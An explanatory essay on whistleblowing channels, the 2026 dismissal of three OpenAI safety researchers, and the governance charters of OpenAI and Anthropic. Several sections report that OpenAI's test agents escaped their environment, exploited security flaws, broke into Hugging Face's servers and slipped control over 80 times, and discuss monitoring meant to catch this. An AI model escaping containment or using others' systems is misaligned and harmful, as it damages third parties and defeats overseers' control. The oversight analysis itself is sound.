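A generous company policy is still weaker than a law, because the company can usually rewrite it and an employee may not be able to enforce it in court. Published frameworks offer little independent oversight to compensate. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check, without waiting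 for an employee to complain, whether a safety review had taken place. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

### A report about the chief executive

Most reporting channels work well enough when a junior employee accuses a colleague, but they have difficulty when the accused can fire whoever opens the report. At Theranos, Tyler Shultz sent his complaint directly to Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive. A modern hotline could produce much the same result if its operator passed complaints to a lawyer or head of human resources whose job and pay depended on the chief executive.

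SB 53 lets the company choose who receives reports. LawAI warns that the recipient could be the company's own lawyers, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's earlier policy for routing reports through the legal team that would also have to defend the company against a whistleblower.

The rule for accused officers removes the company's duty to send them the quarterly report, but it doesn't expressly forbid anyone from telling them about it. A general counsel who privately warned an accused chief executive might be acting against the rule's purpose without clearly breaking the rule. The rule also doesn't prevent an accused chief executive from choosing the investigator. At Enron, the general counsel made that choice after Watkins complained.

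Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed a similar conflict for the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to this officer, and the company promised a way to take reports about the officer to one or more directors. A complaint about the chief executive would need the same route, since the officer may be the chief executive's colleague and subordinate.

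Going to the board can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo about the company's security with some of its directors before he was fired in 2024. He alleges that the company told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of just warned, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. If his account is right, the directors who received the memo did not protect him from being fired over it.

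The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's procedure, which sends accounting complaints to independent directors, is a better model. An AI company could use a similar procedure for safety reports. Reports about the chief executive would go directly to an independent director and an outside lawyer whom the chief executive can't dismiss, and that director would have to tell the other independent directors within a day or two. This would make it harder for one director sympathetic to the chief executive to suppress a report.

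The board could then test the channel using Soltes's method. An outside lawyer could file an invented complaint against the chief executive, with only one or two directors knowing in advance, and find out how long the complaint took to reach the rest of the board and whether the chief executive heard about it first.

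## Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers replied that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that two of them had jobs that required talking to outside experts. OpenAI had by then had a public policy against retaliation for about two years. A reporting policy mostly covers formal complaints, so it gives little guidance on what an employee may write to a researcher at another organisation.

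Two days before news of the dismissals broke, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn them about weak monitoring, months before one of the company's tests went badly wrong. The Times didn't name the employees, and no public evidence links their emails to the dismissals.

### From the breach to the lawmakers' letter

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

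Before dismissing the three, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones. It found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, used disappearing messages, which are deleted after a set time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, saying that OpenAI had fired the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information and broke company policy (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

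On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. OpenAI replied on X the next day, calling the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust" and saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

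Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on October 29 about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

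The lawmakers set a deadline of November 13, but OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer. It may have replied privately, and a letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, doesn't require a response. OpenAI did answer an earlier letter about security that Representative Casar and dozens of colleagues sent in August. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar complained that neither OpenAI's reply nor Anthropic's was as transparent as the lawmakers had asked.

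### Two accounts of the same conduct

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they mishandled information | An investigation confirmed that they did | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside | Copies of what they sent, if METR, Greenblatt or others still have them |
| Whether the rules were clear | They broke "clear policies" | OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation | Dated copies of the policies, and any written permission |
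| Why OpenAI dismissed them | A breach of trust | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was the way he communicated with METR; Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | The investigators' findings, and messages between the people who decided |

Both sides could be partly right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled rules for its first joint investigation with outsiders. Korbak might then have broken the general policy while doing what his role seemed to require. But even if his job involved talking to METR, that didn't give him permission to share everything with them.

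Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which partly means that people can still oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Those directors and executives could confirm or deny much of this, but their support for the project wouldn't prove that they had approved each document.

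Wang's case is different because it concerns an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. Her account should be the easiest to check, since both requests and the message to the executive probably left timestamps.

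Most of these records belong to OpenAI, and people who lose their jobs usually lose access to their work email on the same day. The three may therefore be unable to produce the evidence that would clear them, if it exists, unless they sue. OpenAI may not want to publish personnel matters, and describing exactly what someone leaked could make the leak worse, but it could still show the file to independent directors or to the committee that the researchers wrote to.

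The researchers also deny being the source for an article in The Information about a supposed AI design that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their own work, which is a reason to believe their denial but doesn't prove it. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if several people had sent METR similar material and it dismissed only the one who kept raising concerns, but much stronger if it had dismissed people from other teams for similar breaches.

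The evidence also doesn't show whether any senior executive's motive mattered. Even Balesni accuses OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first, which is closer to commercial pressure than to capture by an individual. The dismissals would amount to capture if an executive had used them to keep bad news from the safety committee, but there is no public evidence of that. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could leave the committee less well informed, because all three people worked on safety or monitoring.

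### The emails about monitoring

The two employees' warnings became public on September 29. The Times article, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reports that the employees had emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

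OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Pusateri also said that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

The Times reporters read the emails, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warning, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. It's also hard to know how much weight the executives should have given the emails at the time. If staff had sent 50 warnings about 50 different risks that spring, one of them might look prophetic by August even if the executives had handled all 50 sensibly. But these two employees were warning about a general problem, that the company couldn't properly see what its models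 were doing, which is a reason for concern whether or not an accident follows.

Better monitoring might well have helped. In October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That result somewhat overstates how well the monitors work, because the people who built them already knew what had happened. OpenAI also had more direct evidence. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in the weeks before the breach, the company failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

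Like Sherron Watkins's letter to Enron's chief executive, the emails survived and quickly reached people who could act. The executives who answered them may have had the authority to set the testing schedule, in which case they used it poorly. Staff told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). It is unclear who answered the two employees, or whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the exchange. An executive who kept such a warning from a committee entitled to see it would be much closer to taking control of safety decisions than one who read it and disagreed.

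The emails became useful again after the breach. In October, the lawmakers pointed out that OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar's first letter didn't mention the employees' warnings. Whoever wrote the reply may not have known about the warnings, but the lawmakers couldn't have noticed the omission without the emails.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the breach that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Those signs are separate from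 the employees' emails, which were months old by then. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and learned of the breach only when Hugging Face reported it.

Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Pusateri's reply that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports about the breach and strengthened its safeguards.

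The two sides also disagree about records. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that list is complete, newspaper reporters had read internal emails that OpenAI had not given to the attorney general. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

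No court has tested these allegations, and the state makes them "on information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but may not have direct knowledge. "Ignored" and "missed" are also different accusations, because missing a sign shows a need for better monitoring, while ignoring it means someone saw it and did nothing. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company as defendants, but no executives. The state could add people later, and the case may force OpenAI to produce messages showing who knew what.

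### Do disappearing messages protect the people who use them?

An employee might turn on disappearing messages to hide a leak, but might also have innocent reasons, such as protecting messages if a phone is lost or keeping embarrassing remarks about colleagues private. OpenAI staff also had some reason to distrust the company's own systems, since independent researchers told the Times they had found flaws that let them read employees' internal communications.

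How suspicious the setting looks should depend on how many honest people use it. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that a particular researcher leaked something. Suppose also that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages, and so do 60% of researchers who have leaked nothing. Finding the setting turned on raises the chance of a leak only to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

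If only 10% of the innocent researchers used it, the chance would rise to 50%. An investigator who doesn't know how common the setting is among comparable staff can therefore learn very little from it.

Disappearing messages can hurt an innocent person more than a guilty one, because someone who didn't leak loses the best evidence of it. Sutskever took a similar risk in 2023 when he sent his memo by disappearing email, although a copy survived. An employee who wants privacy would be safer writing a dated note after each conversation, leaving out anything confidential, and giving it to her own lawyer. The note would be weaker evidence than the messages, but she could produce it later.

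OpenAI could also object to disappearing messages without suspecting a leak. The state had announced its investigation in August, so anyone who used them to discuss the breach might have been destroying evidence. The public does not know whether the chats with Greenblatt were about the breach. If they were, a rule against disappearing messages would protect the record that regulators need, but it would also make confidential conversations with outsiders riskier.

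### Policing a real leak

Some leaks do serious damage. An outsider who learned how OpenAI's agents escaped could use the same flaws, and a competitor could copy an unreleased design. The researchers accept that The Information's article contained leaked information, and say the leak set back their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. A company that never punished leaks would also find it harder to let safety staff see sensitive material.

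A leak investigation gives executives a respectable reason to search the messages of people they already find troublesome. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he probably sympathises with the three people dismissed, but his argument doesn't depend on their innocence. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment, and outsiders have only the company's assurance that it acted fairly.

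Oversight by someone outside the executives' control could make the process more credible. The company might require an independent director to approve any search of a safety researcher's phone and to read the evidence before a dismissal. The director would need to ask whether the rule was in writing before the researcher allegedly broke it, and whether the company had enforced it against people who caused no trouble. Outsiders have found ways into internal messages, so investigators should also rule out a technical breach before concluding that an employee leaked a document.

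Clear rules will matter more as companies work more closely with outside evaluators. In September, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. Many more staff would then have jobs like Korbak's, deciding several times a day what they can tell someone from another organisation. The law gives them little help, since SB 53 protects reports to certain officials and colleagues but doesn't expressly protect a conversation with METR or Greenblatt.

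### What the remaining staff expect of each other

In their open letter, the three employees warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral judges of this, and they were no longer at the company when they wrote the letter. But the dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI acted in good faith and all three broke the rules, because colleagues who can't tell which rules the three broke have a reason to avoid doing anything similar.

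In the threshold game, each of ten staff objects only if at least 75% confident that five or more of the other nine will too. Suppose each colleague is 70% likely to object before the dismissals, which makes the chance of five or more objecting 90%. Afterwards, half of the staff believe OpenAI's explanation and remain as willing as before. The other half think the company punished people for raising concerns, and their likelihood of objecting falls to 40%. If nobody knows who believes what, each colleague now seems 55% likely to object, and the chance that five or more will do so falls to 62%. This is below the 75% threshold, so all ten stay silent, including those who think the dismissals were fair.

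A quiet dismissal would have had less effect, because most employees wouldn't have known about it or wouldn't have known that others did. The researchers say they didn't give the news to the media. They may have added to the problem by telling everyone at OpenAI in their letter that colleagues are frightened, which gives each employee a reason to expect less support.

Publicity can also help people who want to object. The three mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July petition about controlling the speed of AI development, so staff know that many colleagues share at least some of their concerns. But signing a petition to the government is much safer than challenging one's own chief executive. The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which staff had posted in 2023 to bring Altman back.

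They also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do that without discussing the three, by listing what staff may share with an evaluator, who can approve exceptions, and which messaging apps they may use. If it announced the rules to everyone at once, an engineer with a worrying test result would know what she could safely tell METR, and that her colleagues knew it too.

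## Charters at OpenAI and Anthropic: who may decide, who must be told

OpenAI's founders worried about who would control advanced AI before they had built any. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Two years later, the founders also worried about one of themselves gaining control of it.

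In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders, including Musk, agreed that the organization, then purely a nonprofit, needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman warned in an email to Musk and Altman that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had told them he didn't want that control, but they thought the negotiation had shown otherwise.

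Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear and argued that OpenAI should therefore not build a structure that made one possible. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they also questioned Altman, saying they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment during the negotiations and asking how AGI connected to his "political goals". Musk and Altman could each read what the email said about the other. Sutskever criticised Altman again in a 2023 memo, but kept that one from Altman.

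Musk apparently argued that the founders' ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed because they expected OpenAI to become much more important than any individual once it was on track to AGI. In November 2023, the staff's threat to leave was very powerful, but it helped the chief executive against the board.

The emails are good evidence that the founders saw the danger of control by one person, but weaker evidence that this fear determined OpenAI's structure. The founders were also bargaining over shares and jobs, and OpenAI published some of the emails to defend itself against Musk. Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with Altman as chief executive and a board that could dismiss him.

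### OpenAI's principles and its working rules

In 2018, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI commits to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and states that its main duty is to humanity. But the Charter doesn't name anyone who must approve a release, or explain what staff should do or whom they should contact if an executive ignores the principles.

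OpenAI's working rules are in its corporate documents, which changed in 2025. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped the idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. That October, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, as Fortune (2025) reported.

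The foundation exercises this control through a special class of shares, according to OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the agreement doesn't describe that power as exclusive, so other shareholders might have it too. When directors decide safety or security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Hedley, the former employee who doubted that the foundation's directors would remove themselves, called this rule a "silver lining", according to Obsolete.

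The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, also has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. This right comes from a contract between the foundation and the company, while the committee's other powers come from a resolution that the foundation's board passed in September 2024. A board can normally replace its own resolutions by majority vote, so unless the bylaws make this harder, the foundation's directors could weaken the committee without amending either organisation's founding documents. They would have to give California's attorney general advance notice, but the agreement doesn't specify how much, and the state has no express right to refuse.

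At first, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two such directors, including Kolter, within a year. California required one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. Read strictly, "current" would mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, so a newcomer might satisfy Delaware's condition but not California's. Either way, two such directors could raise an alarm but would probably not have enough votes to replace the company's directors.

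OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to weaken its special shares or to move either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the foundation's expense, and can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The state has strong rights when OpenAI changes who controls the company, but OpenAI doesn't have to tell the state about a skipped safety review.

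Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The 2023 dismissal is some evidence that it had, since the nonprofit's board used its strongest power, but the outcome supports his broader doubt about whether that power works.

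### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its seven founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, later arranged for outside trustees to choose most of its directors. The five trustees form an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic has said the Trust's rules insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that gave it power over a gradually increasing number of board seats, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

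Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no at the company now that it is public. Anthropic divides power among five classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
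| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | The other 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

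The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The founders and public shareholders elect the other three, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. The founders have 50.1% of that vote, so they can outvote all the public shareholders combined.

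No single founder controls the 50.1%, because at least four of the seven have to agree. Even if the Amodeis voted together, they would need two of the other five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose their place in that company by quitting, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" to remove them. A chief executive whom the board dismissed over a disagreement might therefore keep a vote in Anthropic's largest voting bloc.

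The Trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling the Trust's board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the four was vacant in early October 2026, after a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but perhaps not in a vote on whether a model needed another review, so the vacancy could have let him decide whether to release a model.

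### Changing the Trust, and keeping it informed

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. This protected the company if the trustees behaved badly, but it also limited how firmly the trustees could oppose the shareholders.

By October 2026, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation allowed the Trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only if both the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After the prospectus appeared, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On that reading, the founders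 need the employees' support, so the employees' votes could decide whether the Trust survives a dispute with the founders.

The Trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, but not of an ordinary release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

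Anthropic's safety policy filled part of this gap. Under the 2025 version, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that a model did not need stronger safeguards, they had to share that decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. This right was much more useful than notice of a merger, but it depended on the two executives following the policy, and the company could rewrite it with the board's approval after consulting the Trust.

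Since its stock market listing, Anthropic has generally had to announce amendments to its certificate or bylaws, and the departure of a chief executive or director, within four business days. The listing also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation.

### Five points of comparison

Five features of a company's charter matter most when an executive tries to get round the safety rules.

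| Design point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Power to remove the chief executive | The company's board can do it, and the foundation can replace that board | The board can do it, and the founders cannot vote out the Trust's four directors |
| Information that doesn't pass through the chief executive | The safety committee's chair gets what the company's directors get, and the foundation can seek access to staff and models | Directors can inspect records, and the Trust gets notice of some major actions |
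| Duty to write down exceptions to safety rules | None in the agreement with California | None among the Trust's known notice rights |
| Notice when rules change | The state hears in advance about changes to the committee's authority and some changes of control | Investors hear about charter amendments within days, and the Trust's rights cover only certain actions |
| Difficulty of amendment | The foundation must approve major changes, but can probably change the committee's powers itself | Converting the Trust's share needs its consent, but the founders and employees can together overrule it |

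On paper, Anthropic has the stronger design for removing a chief executive, because people outside the company choose a majority of the directors who could do it. At OpenAI, Altman and nearly all the directors who would have decided whether to dismiss him sat on both boards when the new structure began.

OpenAI's rules restrict what directors may consider more than Anthropic's do. Anthropic's directors must balance the company's public purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of everyone the company affects. A court is unlikely to interfere with how they do that. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation whose lenders had taken control of it. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the law protects such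 directors if their decision was informed and disinterested, among other conditions. Directors can therefore defend a decision much more easily if they can show what they read before making it.

Neither company's arrangements give overseers enough independent information. At OpenAI, Kolter has a right to the information the company shares with its directors, so anything the chief executive keeps from them can also stay hidden from Kolter. The foundation's right to seek access to employees could be more valuable, though someone has to know which employee to ask. If the company refuses access, the foundation's board makes the final decision about what it reasonably needs.

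California's SB 53 requires large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to publish a new version of their published safety framework within 30 days of materially changing it, along with their reasons for the change. But an executive who ignores the framework for one release hasn't changed it, so this rule wouldn't require the company to announce anything.

### An order to release without the required review

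Suppose the chief executive of each company tells Daniel on Tuesday that reviewers have waived a mandatory review, and orders him to release the model on Friday.

At OpenAI, the chief executive would be overriding the safety committee's approval right. But the agreement with California doesn't require anyone to put the supposed waiver in writing or send it to the committee. Kolter would learn of the order if it came up at a board meeting or somebody told him. Daniel's best move would be to email Kolter and ask for a copy of the waiver. If the committee confirmed that no waiver existed, it could halt the release before Friday without asking the company's board.

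At Anthropic, Daniel could write to the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Anthropic announced in April that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. He has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience with regulators who review products before sale. If the committee can't stop a release on its own, he and Liddell would need two more votes on a full board of seven. The trustees could remove directors who failed to act, but probably not by Friday.

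OpenAI's structure therefore allows a faster halt, while Anthropic's outside directors are better placed to dismiss the chief executive afterwards. At both companies, the outcome depends on whether Daniel writes to the right person in time.

Either company could make the order harder to give. It could forbid staff to put a model on its servers without written approval from the review committee's secretary, and require every exception to go to all the directors before it took effect. Daniel would then have a simple reason to refuse and wouldn't have to accuse anyone of lying. The chief executive would have to forge an approval or ask Daniel to break a rule that everyone knew. Both are riskier than making a false remark in private, and a forged approval would be excellent evidence.

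### An office that answers to the directors

The list of exceptions should be kept by someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the next release. NASA faced this problem after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven crew members. The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or costs.

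An AI company could set up a safety office on the same lines. Independent directors would set its budget and appoint its head, whom only they could dismiss. The office would have its own access to test results, so it could check that a review had taken place without relying on the chief executive. The Federal Reserve already requires part of this at large American banks, where the chief risk officer must report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive.

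Such an office fails if nobody runs it. Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and collapsed in March 2023. The vacancy was only one of the bank's many problems, but it shows that a company can lose a safeguard without abolishing it. It would help to set a deadline for filling vacancies and have an independent director do the job in the meantime. The same kind of deadline could apply to the Trust's seats on Anthropic's board.

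Protection from dismissal has limits too. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a government agency. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A company's safety chief might likewise win a lawsuit long after the model in dispute had been released. Delaying any dismissal until the independent directors had met the safety chief alone would be safer, because the chief executive couldn't then complete the dismissal before telling the directors.

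The office would also need enough expert staff to form its own view. Researchers borrowed from the team that built the model might hesitate to criticise colleagues they would soon rejoin.

### Employees on the board

Employees could also elect one or more directors. German law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, though the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties. At an AI company, an employee director could inspect records as other directors do, and would know the staff well enough to recognise when a management presentation had left something out. Ruth could go to a colleague with a vote on the board instead of guessing which outside director might listen to her.

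Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform that removed worker seats from the boards of some new companies. In 2021, they reported that companies with worker directors did not invest less and seemed to build up more capital. This may somewhat reassure investors who fear that worker directors would damage a business, but the study didn't look at safety.

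Worker directors don't always find out about misconduct either. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015, after outside researchers found unusually high emissions on the road.

Employees may also support the executive the board is trying to restrain. An employee director elected at OpenAI on November 20, 2023 would almost certainly have voted to bring Altman back. Employee directors are therefore more useful for informing a board than for deciding whether a popular chief executive should stay. A secret ballot would at least show how many employees privately agreed with their colleagues' public position.

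Anthropic's employee shares give staff more limited representation. The shares carry votes only on certain protections and don't give staff a director who can ask questions before a release. If the founders ever asked employees to help overrule the Trust, the employees would need to hear the trustees' side directly from the trustees. Otherwise, the founders could control both the proposal and nearly everything the voters knew about it.

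### What formal powers cannot settle

Investors and staff can make it impractical for a board to use a formal power, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's public shareholders have too few votes to do this at a shareholders' meeting, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt employees. The listing may also help a board, because employees of a listed company can sell their shares on the stock market once any initial restrictions end. Their money therefore depends less on a dismissed executive returning than it did at OpenAI.

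Slow decisions also cost money. Suppose reviews delay ten releases a year by a week each, and each week's delay costs the company $50 million, for a total of $500 million a year. If the reviews prevent one $20 billion disaster every 20 years, they save an average of $1 billion a year, twice what the delays cost. If they prevent one every 50 years, they save only $400 million a year, which is less than the delays cost. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so two honest directors could disagree about the same review. Delay can also harm users when the new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

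A company could reduce that drawback by making it easier to stop a release than to skip a review. For example, one committee member could halt a release for three days, and the halt would lapse unless the full committee renewed it. In an emergency, the chief executive could release an urgent fix without a full review, but would have to notify every director in writing at the time.

The overseers can also come under an executive's influence. Anthropic's trustees elect one another every year, so three who sympathised with the chief executive could replace the other two within twelve months and then choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026, its trustees included a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert, a physicist and the head of a global health charity. Such people may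 be hard to intimidate, but they would probably need independent technical advice to judge whether an executive was describing a model accurately.

OpenAI has a similar weakness. Directors who sit on both its boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that helps choose nominees for the board. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Trust still elects its own four directors.

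Longer terms would make it harder to replace independent overseers quickly, but also harder to remove overseers whom an executive has won over. Anthropic will face this trade-off after most of its founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Its directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year.

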